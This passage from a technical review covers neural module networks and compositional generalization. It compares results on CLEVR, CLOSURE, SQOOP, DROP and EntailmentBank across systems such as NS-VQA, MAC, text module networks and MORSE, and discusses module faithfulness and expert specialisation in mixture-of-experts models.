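| Vector modules, answers only | 40.8 | 89.5–98.5 |
| MAC, answers only | 93.0 | 80.7–99.0 |

With 36 program labels per test, NS-VQA made almost no errors. Even without those labels, it recovered almost completely on six tests.

On the "and" test, answer-only training mostly failed. The generator gave the right programs such a low probability that REINFORCE never sampled them. More training on the same examples would not have helped unless something also changed which programs were sampled.

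MAC doesn't have to find a discrete program, so every example gives it a usable error signal. This helped most on the "and" test, where its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0%. On the comparison tests it reached only 80.7% and 83.3%, well below its normal level. MAC improved on six of the seven tests but often recovered only partly, whereas the program-based systems recovered either almost fully or hardly at all.

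### "Constrained to the seed lexicon"

Bahdanau and colleagues add that program-based systems need seed programs to start training and are afterwards "constrained to the seed lexicon". The generator can combine the functions in those programs but can't add new ones. CLOSURE doesn't measure how much this limits the systems, because all its questions use CLEVR's own functions.

It is easy to confuse a missing function with a missing word. The team mentions "Are all the balls small?" as a question that requires reasoning outside CLEVR's scope. But CLEVR's functions can express it by checking that there are as many small balls as balls:

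`equal_integer(count(filter_shape(sphere, scene())), count(filter_size(small, filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))`

The program generator only has to learn to map "all" to this pattern, and a few program labels could be enough to teach it. More labels wouldn't help with "What color is the object with a unique shape?", because no combination of CLEVR's functions answers it correctly in every scene.

This limit remains even with better perception. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that large pretrained models can now identify symbols in raw input well enough, and that the remaining problem is deciding which symbols and which program a task needs. In its experiments, programs made symbolic reasoning more reliable, but people had to specify them, which greatly limited where the method could be used.

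### How finely to divide the work

Even with a fixed list of operators, designers must choose how many networks carry them out. One network could handle every operator, or each operator could have its own. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared these extremes with a middle option, one network for each group of related operators, such as those about colour. They gave every system the correct programs.

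The main test used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness. Training included only some of the 450 combinations of these properties. All the systems scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the middle option did best, in some cases by about 15 points. It helped most in the image encoder, the first stage, which extracts visual features. Earlier module networks had usually shared this encoder among all operators. Training on ten times as many images with the same combinations made no difference.

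A harder version of SQOOP showed only the two objects in the question, so each object appeared with only one other object in all its training images. Accuracy for the tree layout fell from nearly 100% to 84% with shared modules and 88.5% with a module for each word. MAC reached 66% and FiLM 77%. A correct layout still helped, but it no longer ensured near-perfect recombination once the images were as repetitive as the questions.

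The results on CLEVR depend on what is new:

| Vector modules with correct programs, accuracy (%) | One shared image encoder | One encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar colours and shapes | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Swapped colours (CLEVR-CoGenT) | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| CLOSURE, average of seven tests | 94.4 | 80.6 |

Separate encoders helped with new combinations of colour and shape but lowered accuracy on familiar ones. On CLOSURE, they did worse on all seven tests. D'Amario and colleagues note that CLOSURE was their only experiment in which the program layouts changed between training and testing. They suggest that having more separate parts increases the number of possible networks, so a new layout may produce a network less like any seen in training. A design that helps a system recombine properties can therefore make it worse at recombining operators. The designers also have to choose the groups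 by hand.

### Modules made of Transformers

The generic networks in the original tests were soon out of date. Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with Transformers. In their CLEVR system, each module is one Transformer layer, and the program determines which layers the system stacks or joins in a tree. All the systems below trained on CLEVR:

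| System | Input at test time | CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | question | 57.4 |
| Standard Transformer | correct program, as text | 64.5 |
| Transformer modules, stacked | correct program, as structure | 90.9 |
| Transformer modules, in a tree | correct program, as structure | 95.4 |
| Vector modules | correct program, as structure | 94.4 |

All of these systems scored 97–98% on ordinary CLEVR questions. The Transformer in the second row received the same program as the modules but still scored about 31 points lower than the tree. The gain therefore depends on building the network to follow the program's structure as well as having the right program.

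Yamada and colleagues then varied how they assigned operators to modules, and found that using the same module for an operator every time mattered more than grouping related operators. Each version used a stack of 12 modules, which gave it as many weights as the 12-layer Transformer. Accuracy on CLOSURE was 93.7% when they grouped related operators in the same module and 93.0% when they grouped operators at random. It fell to 68.4% when they assigned modules by position in the program, so that the same module performed different operators in different questions.

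Their system also complicates the interface explanation. Its modules pass each other 150 image tokens of 768 numbers each, for a total of more than 115,000 numbers, even more than the tensor modules pass. A narrow interface may have fixed the older design, but recombination can't require one in general.

The advantage was specific to new arrangements of operators. On CLEVR-CoGenT, the Transformer modules in a tree scored 80.1%, about the same as a standard Transformer at 78.9%. On a set of 200 new questions about photographs, they scored 53.7%, against 52.2% for the Transformer that read the program as text, a difference of three questions. The pretrained generic network LXMERT scored 58.0%. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LXMERT isn't fair, but it suggests that wider training can help more than modules when perception is difficult. They also list the reliance on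 the dataset's programs as a limitation.

### SQOOP in 2026

Researchers still use SQOOP because it lets them set exactly how much recombination a test requires. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) chose it for this reason in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, and write that no other standard dataset offers comparable control. The modules in their system, SyncNet, have no names or assigned operators. Each module has a phase, a direction that changes as the system works, and modules exchange more information when their phases align.

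SyncNet beat six other networks, including FiLM and a Transformer, on the three hardest splits tested, by 5.1 points on the hardest. A version that matched modules by content instead of phase did just as well, so the benefit seems to come from dividing the work among modules rather than from synchrony.

Willems and colleagues left neural module networks out of their comparison because, they argued, these networks generalise well on SQOOP only when people supply both the layout and the word assignment. This is slightly too strong. Networks with find modules learned the tree layout when training began with even odds of using it, and nine of ten systems learned the word assignment once each object had two partners. But the claim is fair for the hardest split when training starts without a favourable guess.

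Larger generic networks have also become more compositional. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) attributes this partly to scale and partly to training that rewards and exercises compositionality, though it adds that challenges remain. The SQOOP experiments with two partners per object give similar evidence on a much smaller scale, since with 144 more training questions most runs learned an assignment that the designers had otherwise supplied.

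## Module networks for questions about text

Software generated the questions in CLEVR, SQOOP and CLOSURE from a known list of operators. When people write the questions, there is no such list, so designers must work out which operators they need. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, tried this with paragraphs instead of pictures. They designed their modules to cover about a quarter of the questions in their benchmark, and even for those, the system needed extra labels for programs and single steps.

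### DROP: counting and arithmetic over paragraphs

The benchmark, *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), has 96,567 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of which describe American football games or history. Workers could submit a question only if a reading-comprehension model failed to answer it. In a sample of 350 questions, 29% needed subtraction, and many others needed counting, sorting or comparison.

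An answer can be a number, a date or a piece of text. The main score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words but none if a number is wrong. Experts scored 96.4, and the best system at the time of release scored 47.0.

### One question, with the distributions

In the text module network, each module passes on a probability distribution. It may be spread over the words of the question, the words of the paragraph, or the numbers or dates in the paragraph. The main modules are:

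| Module | Input → output | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | question words → passage words | locate what the question mentions |
| `filter` | question and passage words → passage words | keep what meets a condition, such as "in the second quarter" |
| `relocate` | question and passage words → passage words | move to a related detail, such as who kicked the goal |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | passage words → numbers or dates | get the number or date that belongs to the highlighted text |
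| `count` | passage words → 0 to 9 | count the highlighted stretches |
| `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | passage words → passage words | keep the item with the largest or smallest number |
| `compare-num-lt` | two highlights → one highlight | keep the item with the smaller number |
| `time-diff` | two highlights → years | subtract one date from the other |
| `span` | passage words → answer | pick out a continuous piece of text |

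Three more comparison modules handle larger numbers, earlier dates and later dates. An LSTM generates the program and, as in Hu and colleagues' system, weights the question words that each module should use. It can only generate programs whose modules have compatible input and output types.

One of the paper's example questions is "How many yards was the longest field goal?" The accompanying paragraph describes a game with field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards and a 40-yard touchdown pass. The program for this question is `find-num(find-max-num(find))`.

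Suppose `find` puts 30% of its weight on each field goal and, by mistake, 10% on the touchdown. `find-max-num` looks up the number that belongs to each and then calculates which would be the largest if it drew three numbers at random from that distribution. If F(n) is the probability of drawing n or less, and m is the next smaller number, then

P(largest = n) = F(n)³ − F(m)³

For 39 yards this is 0.9³ − 0.6³ ≈ 0.51. If each item is linked only to its own number, the distributions look like this:

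| Module | 31 yards | 38 yards | 39 yards | 40 yards (touchdown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| `find-max-num` | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| `find-num` | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The answer, 39, is correct, but the 10% error has grown to 27%. If `find` had assigned more than about 16% to the touchdown, the answer would have been 40. The formula for the maximum has no weights to learn and is correct in any program, but it magnifies some mistakes in its input.

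The formula is also smooth, so error signals can pass back through it to `find`. The system does not need REINFORCE either. For each question q it takes the four most probable programs z and raises the total

Σ p(z | q) p(a | z)

where a is the correct answer. This still leaves the deadlock between generator and modules that Johnson and colleagues described.

### What the labels were

Gupta and colleagues broke the deadlock with labels for a small part of their 20,000 training questions. They wrote rules to produce these labels automatically:

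| Label | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2,000 (10%) | six hand-written question patterns |
| Question words that a step should attend to | the same 2,000 | the same patterns |
| Correct output of `find-num` or `find-date` | 1,000 of those (5%) | rules that match events to nearby numbers and dates |

For "how many yards was the longest touchdown?", the last rule finds every mention of "touchdown" and uses the number nearest to each as a label. Without such labels, the answer gives only the length of the longest touchdown, so `find-num` can fit the data while ignoring the other touchdowns.

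The team also added a training objective that needs no labels. It rewards `find-num`, `find-date` and `relocate` for pointing to something within ten words of their input, because in early experiments they often pointed to distant parts of the paragraph. `count` needed separate training on artificial data, and for the first five passes the system trained only on non-counting questions that had program labels.

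| Training | F1 with BERT | F1 without BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| No labels for step outputs | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| No nearness objective | training failed | 57.3 |

BERT is a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. The assumption that related things appear close together added about 16 points without BERT, while the labels for step outputs added only about one.

### Six kinds of question

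The team read a sample of questions to see which opening words their modules could handle, then selected questions with those openings. This gave 21,800 questions, a quarter of the DROP questions with public answers. The strongest competitor on this subset was MTMSN, from *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019). MTMSN also uses BERT but does not generate a multi-step program. It has a separate way of predicting the answer for each type of reasoning, so it is not fully generic.

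| Kind of question | Module network (F1) | MTMSN (F1) | Share of subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 92.7 | 85.1 | 19.3 |
| Find a number | 86.1 | 80.7 | 13.5 |
| Find a name or other detail | 69.7 | 66.6 | 12.8 |
| Subtract dates | 75.4 | 72.5 | 17.9 |
| Compare dates | 82.6 | 85.2 | 18.6 |
| Count | 55.7 | 61.6 | 17.6 |
| All | 77.4 | 76.5 | 100 |

An overall lead of 0.9 points is small for a subset chosen to suit the modules. The lead was larger when both systems trained on only 10–25% of the data, which suggests that the built-in operators left the network with less to learn. But the test questions used the same kinds of programs as the training questions, so these scores don't measure compositional generalization.

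With an extra module for addition and subtraction, the system scored 65.4 on all of DROP, compared with 72.8 for MTMSN. Most of the errors came from missing operators. "Which racial groups are smaller than 2%?" needs a filter that tests a number, and "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" needs a separate count for each player. Gupta and colleagues write that it is not always clear how to design a module for such steps. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022) later addressed part of this gap, reporting a gain of 17.7 points on a new subset of DROP that includes arithmetic questions.

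Training on questions outside the operators' reach also made the modules worse at their intended tasks. When no program fits a question, the generator still picks one, and training adjusts that program's modules to produce the answer anyway. Low coverage can therefore harm a system with learned modules even on questions it could otherwise answer, so the team trained on a subset. Hand-written executors like NS-VQA's don't have this problem because their operators are fixed.

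### Modules that don't do what their names say

The evidence that modules in the first module network had learned their roles was informal. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether modules learn their roles. They call a module faithful if its output is what a person would expect from its name.

Their first test used NLVR2, in which a system must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. The modules were built on LXMERT and were given a correct program for every sentence. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each step should select. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, but the highest achievable score was 0.89 because the object detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

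| System | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, restricted counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, box labels | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was the least faithful. Its `count` module had access to the image features, so it could count the right objects even when `find` had selected the wrong ones. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. The restricted counter has fewer than 300 weights and receives only the selected boxes and how much they overlap, so its accuracy depends on `find` selecting the right boxes.

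Hiding the other words addresses a different leak, in which a Transformer's representation of "llamas" also carries information about the words around it. For a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none of them were eating. With the rest of the sentence hidden, the module selected them.

The box labels came from existing annotations of other photographs. Together, the remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still far below the upper bound, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

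The second test applied an extended version of the text module network to all of DROP. Annotators marked the correct output of each step for 215 questions. The measure here is

−Σ log(weight the module puts on span i)

summed over the correct spans, so lower is better. The weights must add up to 1, so a module that should find three separate touchdowns can score no better than 3 log 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing systems.

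| Training on DROP | F1 | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Program labels and step-output labels | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| No program labels, with a black-box module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, no black-box module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

Labels for step outputs made the modules much more faithful without reducing accuracy. The black-box module, called `extract-answer`, takes the answer directly from the paragraph and can replace any missing operator. Adding it raised F1 by 2.7 points but made the other modules less faithful, partly because they get no training whenever the generator selects `extract-answer` instead.

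The team then tested whether faithful modules work better in new combinations. On NLVR2, the least faithful model tended to do best when the test programs were longer or combined modules in new ways. On DROP, however, the team trained on questions that needed "largest" or "more than" and tested on questions that needed "smallest" or "less than", with correct programs throughout, and F1 was 32.3 without step-output labels and 78.3 with them.

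A likely reason for the large gain on DROP is that `find-min-num` is a fixed formula applied to the output of `find-num`. If training on "longest" questions makes the earlier steps find only the longest touchdown, the formula can't select any other.

### Learning from answers alone

Rule-based labels are easy to produce only when the questions follow recognisable patterns. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (Saha, Joty and Hoi, 2021) presents a system designed to work without them. Like the first module network, it gets its program from an off-the-shelf dependency parser, which splits the question into phrases. Neural modules use these phrases to find relevant numbers and dates. The system then picks one of six exact operations (count, maximum, minimum, sum, difference, or 100 minus a percentage) and the numbers to apply it to.

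There are about 12,000 such choices for an average question, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. At first, the system samples choices and, among those that give the right answer, reinforces the one to which it already assigns the highest probability. After a few passes it switches to REINFORCE. It also keeps a version of the nearness objective.

The team tested it on the 5,800 questions in DROP's development set that have numerical answers:

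| System | Labels besides answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text module network | none | 11.7 |
| Text module network | programs, question words, step outputs | 58.1 |
| GenBERT, a generic language model | none | 42.3 |
| Saha and colleagues | none | 51.0 |
| MTMSN | reasoning types and arithmetic expressions | 75.0 |

Saha and colleagues' model recovered most of the performance that the text module network lost without its labels, and it beat a generic model trained on the same answers. It does not handle questions whose answer is a name or a phrase, or questions that need more than one discrete operation, though they estimate that one is enough for 90% of the training questions. It still scored 24 points below MTMSN.

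Their system scored 66.5% on the 800 numerical questions in the original subset, close to the 68.6% that the text module network scored with all its labels. The network's results on these questions are hard to interpret because partial labels can be worse than none. It scored 62.1% with no extra labels but only 42.4% when just the program labels were missing.

Even with exact operations, the system sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. The team checked 334 correct answers that the system could also have reached by another calculation, and found faulty reasoning behind 28 of them (8.4%).

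### Assembling modules softly

Another way to avoid a discrete choice of program is to run every module at each step and average the outputs. Jiang and Bansal (2019) did this in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* with four modules: `Find`, `Relocate`, `Compare` and `NoOp`, which does nothing. A controller predicts how suitable each module is for the step and weights its output accordingly. Because the outputs are averaged, the whole system can learn by ordinary backpropagation.

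They worked on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. `Find` should locate Shirley Temple, and `Relocate` should go from her to the position. The question doesn't name Temple, and the dataset doesn't label her as the link, so they wrote a rule that identifies the linking entity as the title of one supporting document if that title also appears in the other.

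Their network scored 62.7 F1, compared with 55.8 for a generic network with the same text encoder. Without the rule-made labels for the linking entity it scored 57.2, so most of its lead depended on them. The full network was more robust than the generic one when the researchers added misleading documents that defeat shortcuts, getting 44.7% of answers exactly right against 34.0%. With BERT, however, its lead on the ordinary test shrank to 0.6 F1 (71.3 against 70.7). None of the four modules does arithmetic, so they could not replace the DROP operators.

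### Existing systems as modules

Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, avoided training new modules at all. Their system, ModularQA, has two: a question-answering model already trained on SQuAD, a large collection of simple factual questions, and a calculator written in Python. A third model breaks up the original question and sends each part to one of them. For "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?" it produces:

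| Sub-question | Module | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In what year did the services sector rebound? | SQuAD model | 2003 |
| When did the services sector start to take a dip? | SQuAD model | 2002 |
| `diff(2003, 2002)` | calculator | 1 |

The modules exchange text, so anyone can read the intermediate results. The second sub-question mentions a "dip", which the original question only implies. The SQuAD model stays fixed while the system learns to break up questions, so its role can't drift as Subramanian and colleagues observed.

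The team used rules and a text generator to create the sub-questions, rather than labelling them by hand. The rules cover five classes of question and work backwards from the answer. If the answer is 1, for example, they search the paragraph for pairs of numbers or dates that differ by 1. A text generator trained on SQuAD then writes questions that would have those numbers or dates as answers.

The classes that apply to DROP cover 18.7% of its training questions. ModularQA cannot answer counting questions because its SQuAD model returns only one answer at a time. On the questions it covers, ModularQA scored 87.9 F1, against 91.6 for NumNet+V2, a specialised network without modules. ModularQA scored higher than NumNet+V2 when both trained on a fifth of the data (87.0 against 85.4) and on questions that experts had slightly altered to detect reliance on shortcuts (63.3 against 56.2).

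ModularQA also beat the text module network by 92.5 to 79.1 on the questions that both cover, though some of that gap probably comes from ModularQA's larger pretrained models. Its flexibility comes from the wording of the sub-questions, since a single module can handle any simple factual question. Its calculator still has only three hand-chosen functions.

### Language models without modules

General language models can now attempt all of DROP without modules, program labels or a list of operators. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) lists DROP among fifteen benchmarks it describes as saturated, meaning that models score so well that researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions.

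Some of that blame is deserved, because the team threw out 41 of 250 sampled DROP questions as badly written or ambiguous and corrected the answers to six more. Small differences between high scores on the original benchmark therefore mean little.

The models also made real mistakes. When asked which of two events happened second, several leading models of January 2025 named the first one more than 85% of the time. The stronger models that have since replaced them may not do this. In the text module network, "first" and "last" call different operators, so the network gets the order right whenever the program and the dates are right. It still scored only 82.6 F1 on such comparisons, because it also had to find the events and their dates in the paragraph. Some questions, such as whether the Red Terror came after a failed attempt to kill Lenin, required inferring the order from the text, which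 no date operator could do.

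## MORSE: modules that specialise during training

Unlike `count` in the text module network, which its designers built and trained to count, the modules in MORSE have no names or assigned functions. Each is one small part of a Transformer and is supposed to acquire its function through training. Fu and Frank wanted the compositional strength of modules in a model that could move to a new task without anyone writing a new list of operators.

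### Building a tree of inferences

MORSE receives a hypothesis and some sentences, and has to show step by step how the hypothesis follows from them. In one example, the hypothesis is that puddles of water will increase in heat energy. Sentence 1 places the puddles outside during the day, and sentence 4 is the rule that anything outside during the day receives sunlight. The correct output, an *entailment tree*, has three steps:

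| Step | Combines | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sentences 1 and 4 | the puddles will receive sunlight |
| 2 | sentence 3 and the conclusion of step 1 | the puddles will increase in temperature |
| 3 | sentence 2 and the conclusion of step 2 | the hypothesis |

The model has to choose what to combine and also write the intermediate conclusions.

Fu and Frank used two collections of trees. EntailmentBank has 1,840 trees about school science, whose steps fall into six types, such as applying a rule (step 1 above) or substitution (a mirror is a reflective object, so what holds for reflective objects holds for mirrors). The DBpedia trees are synthetic and chain six rules about family relations. One is that if C is A's parent and B is C's spouse, then B is A's parent. A compositional model should be able to reuse these types and rules in longer trees, but MORSE gets no label for the type or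 rule a step uses.

### Attention heads as modules

A Transformer layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel to combine information from different words of the input. MORSE starts from T5, a pretrained Transformer with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. It leaves the lowest 30% of the encoder's layers unchanged. In the layers above, it turns some heads into modules (six of eight in the small version) and keeps the rest as ordinary heads to hold general knowledge.

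Each module has a learned vector r that represents its function, and a learned projection gives each word a vector f. The word enters the module only if the cosine similarity of r and f exceeds a threshold of 0.1. The module then multiplies the word's representation by a mask value:

m = exp(1 − cos(r, f)) if cos(r, f) > 0.1, and m = 0 otherwise

Suppose a module has r = (1, 0) and four words arrive:

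| Word | f | cos(r, f) | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sunlight" | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| "receive" | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| "during" | (1, 7) | 0.14 | 2.36 |
| "of" | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | 0 |

"Of" is excluded, and the other three words are included. Oddly, the weakest match of the three gets the largest value. Fu and Frank say the mask lies between 0 and 1, so the printed formula may have a sign error. With exp(cos − 1), the three words would get 0.82, 0.67 and 0.42.

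MORSE has no program generator. Every module runs in every modular layer, and the only choice is which words each one processes. An ordinary T5 decoder then writes the whole tree in one go.

### Three-step trees

The main test was productivity. MORSE trained on trees with one or two steps and then had to build trees with three. Fu and Frank ran this test directly and also after fine-tuning on some three-step trees (300 for EntailmentBank, 160 for DBpedia). The baseline is an ordinary T5 of the same size trained on the same trees. The numbers after ± are the spread over three runs:

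| Test with T5-Large | Measure | Ordinary T5 | MORSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, direct | F1 for steps | 18.4 ± 1.2 | 19.1 ± 0.9 |
| DBpedia, direct | F1 for steps | 16.9 ± 1.7 | 18.4 ± 1.1 |
| EntailmentBank, fine-tuned | trees with every step right (%) | 40.92 ± 3.18 | 42.57 ± 2.62 |
| DBpedia, fine-tuned | trees with every step right (%) | 80.11 ± 1.43 | 83.76 ± 0.18 |

The EntailmentBank gain after fine-tuning is smaller than the spread between runs. The test set has 101 trees, so the gain amounts to about five more correct trees in total across the three runs. The DBpedia gain is clearly larger than the spread, but it shrank to 0.6 points when Fu and Frank switched to Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions.

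Both models did badly on the direct test, which is the stricter measure of compositional generalization. MORSE modularised only the encoder, and Fu and Frank mainly blame the decoder, which gives low probability to combinations it hasn't seen. Johnson and colleagues' program generator failed in a similar way on long questions.

In the systematicity test, MORSE trained on 1,000 trees of three simple shapes, then on 206 trees that joined two of those shapes. It beat every baseline on all three joined shapes, but each had only 26 to 39 test trees, so one tree changed a score by about three or four points. Every system did worst on the shape that joined subtrees of unequal depth near the top.

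On EntailmentBank's original split with distracting sentences added, MORSE got every step right in 22.0% of trees, compared with 22.9% for the ordinary T5. Filtering words should have helped most in this setting, because some of the sentences are irrelevant.

MORSE also needed detailed labels, even though Fu and Frank removed the need to name the operators. Every training example was a complete tree, with the correct grouping and the wording of each intermediate conclusion. The equivalent for a module network would be a program label plus the correct output of every step.

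### Did the heads specialise?

Fu and Frank switched the modules off one at a time on DBpedia to find out what they had learned. They collected three-step trees in which the first two steps stayed correct and the third went wrong, then counted how often the third step needed each rule. They found 104 to 137 such trees for each module.

| Module | Rules that stand out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 |
| 2 | 4 and 6 |
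| 3 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 5 |

Three modules share rule 5, and no module stands out for rule 1. Fu and Frank note that rules affected by the same module tend to resemble each other. Rules 2 and 5, for example, use similar relations. The modules therefore seem to have specialised roughly by rule similarity, which is far from having one reusable operator per rule.

It is also unclear how much of this division came from the routing. Fu and Frank report no such test for the ordinary T5, and heads in ordinary Transformers specialise too. According to *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), they specialise in distinct stages of training, although a substantial fraction stay redundant. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) examines how many training examples distinct specialised heads need to emerge. MORSE had only 880 short trees from EntailmentBank, which may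 be too few to separate six functions cleanly.

In another experiment, Fu and Frank froze parts of the small version while fine-tuning it on three-step trees. Freezing the modules lowered the share of fully correct trees from 32.7% to 29.7%, a difference of three trees. Freezing the routing as well lowered it to 25.7%. They conclude that the modules carry over to longer trees and that the routing learns to connect them in new ways.

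The score depends on which words the masks let in. The learned masks let in between 21% and 41% of the words, depending on the module. Random masks reduced the score to 15.8% when they let in 20% of the words and to 20.8% when they let in 50%.

### Fixed modules, learned arrangement

MORSE has to learn the modules and the routing together, which is harder than designing the modules by hand and learning only how to arrange them. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) takes the easier approach, with nine hand-designed modules, including `Find`, `Transform` and `And`. Like Jiang and Bansal's network for text, the system takes a weighted average of all its modules' outputs at every step, so it doesn't need REINFORCE.

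The modules communicate through a stack, a pile from which they can take only the top item. For "How many objects are right of the blue object?", `Find` puts a heat map of the blue object on the stack. `Transform` replaces it with a heat map of what lies to the right, and `Answer` uses that map to give the number. The stack keeps modules from changing each other's results in arbitrary ways.

| Accuracy on CLEVR (%) | With program labels | Answers only |
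|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' 2017 modules | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Johnson and colleagues' modules | 96.9 | did not converge |
| Stack neural module network | 96.5 | 93.0 |

Removing the program labels lowered the stack network's accuracy by only 3.5 points. Trained without them, the network put over 98% of the weight on one module at each step, on average, so its soft mixture was almost an ordinary program. Forcing it to choose a single module per step at test time gave 90.0% accuracy. MAC was still more accurate at 98.9%, but people rated the stack network's steps as much clearer.

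These scores are for ordinary CLEVR questions, so they don't show whether an arrangement of modules learned from answers extends to new combinations. On SQOOP's hardest split, it did so only when training began with a favourable guess at that arrangement.

### Programs as a language that has to be easy to learn

In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tried to make learned programs more regular by borrowing a theory of how human languages become compositional. In this theory, each generation learns the language from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech, so irregular forms that are hard to learn tend to disappear.

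Here the "language" is the programs the generator passes to the executor. The team trained both together, had the generator write programs for a sample of questions, and then briefly trained a new generator on those programs. Regular programs are easier to learn in that time than arbitrary ones. The team then trained the new generator with an executor and repeated the cycle.

The team tested this on SHAPES, the small dataset of the first module network, training on seven question templates and holding out five:

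| Program labels | Unseen templates, ordinary training (%) | Unseen templates, iterated learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.5 | 85.8 |
| 135 | 69.2 | 97.1 |

FiLM and MAC scored about 61% without program labels. The improvement is large, but the 135 labels cover every distinct question in the training set, and with 20 labels the results varied by about 15 points between runs.

With 100 program labels on CLEVR, iterated learning raised the vector modules' average accuracy on the seven CLOSURE tests from about 60% to 70%. Accuracy on the "and" test fell from 40.0% to 33.5%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. The modules all had the same generic design, but the labels still supplied the names of the operators. The team calls learning a compositional language without any program labels "thus far infeasible" for visual questions.

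### Fixed arrangement, learned modules

The opposite approach is to fix the arrangement of modules and let training determine what each one does. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the system must choose which of eight candidates completes the pattern.

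The system uses three kinds of network in a fixed order. The first extracts objects, the second extracts their attributes, and the third looks for relationships across the grid, such as a steady increase. The system applies every relationship network to every attribute of every object, so a network that detects a steady increase in size must also work for colour. This pushes it towards detecting increases in general. The tree layout on SQOOP put similar pressure on its modules.

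Trained only on correct choices, the system solved 95.0% of the puzzles in Balanced-RAVEN, compared with 63.9% for the previous best. The team then held out one pairing of attribute and relationship at a time, such as colour with steady increase. The system averaged 90.0% on nine such pairings, compared with 34.7% for an earlier network. Size was not assigned to any particular network, yet one unit's output tracked it almost perfectly.

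This is much stronger evidence of recombination than MORSE's results, but the task suits the design. The researchers knew that the puzzles consist of objects, attributes and relationships, and arranged the network's parts in that order. The network cannot rearrange them for a question with a different structure.

### Why training rarely finds the ideal division

Researchers can measure how well training divides work among modules only if they know the right division in advance. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created artificial tasks where this division is known. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and the name of a rule, and the answer is αx₁ + βx₂, with different α and β for each rule. A modular network gets as many modules as there are rules, from 2 to 32, and ideally each module learns one rule.

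The team trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

| Model | How it chooses modules |
|---|---|
| Single network | has no modules |
| Standard modular network | each module rates its own relevance from the whole input |
| Rule-based routing | a learned router uses only the name of the rule |
| Oracle | the researchers assign one module to each rule |

The oracle performed best in most of the comparisons. The standard modular network did better than the single network, but often only slightly. As the number of rules grew, some modules increasingly tended to go almost unused while others covered several rules. Giving the router only the name of the rule helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

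Modules can thus help even when training fails to find the best use for them. This may have happened in MORSE, where several modules shared rule 5. The problem could be worse with a training set as small as EntailmentBank's than in Mittal and colleagues' experiments, which had unlimited data.

### Specialisation in large language models

Many large language models already contain candidate modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in.

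*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-used experts across nine subject areas, such as mathematics and law, in three models. For each pair of subjects, the number of experts that both used was divided by the number that at least one of them used, and the average was about 0.87. Two subjects that each used eight experts and shared seven would score 7/9, or 0.78, so most subjects used nearly the same experts. The measurement could overstate the overlap because it normally uses the routing at the last token of a question, which may be similar in every subject.

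*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialise, but in narrow operations such as joining parts of words or enforcing a format. The two findings are compatible, because an expert that handles grammar is useful in every subject.

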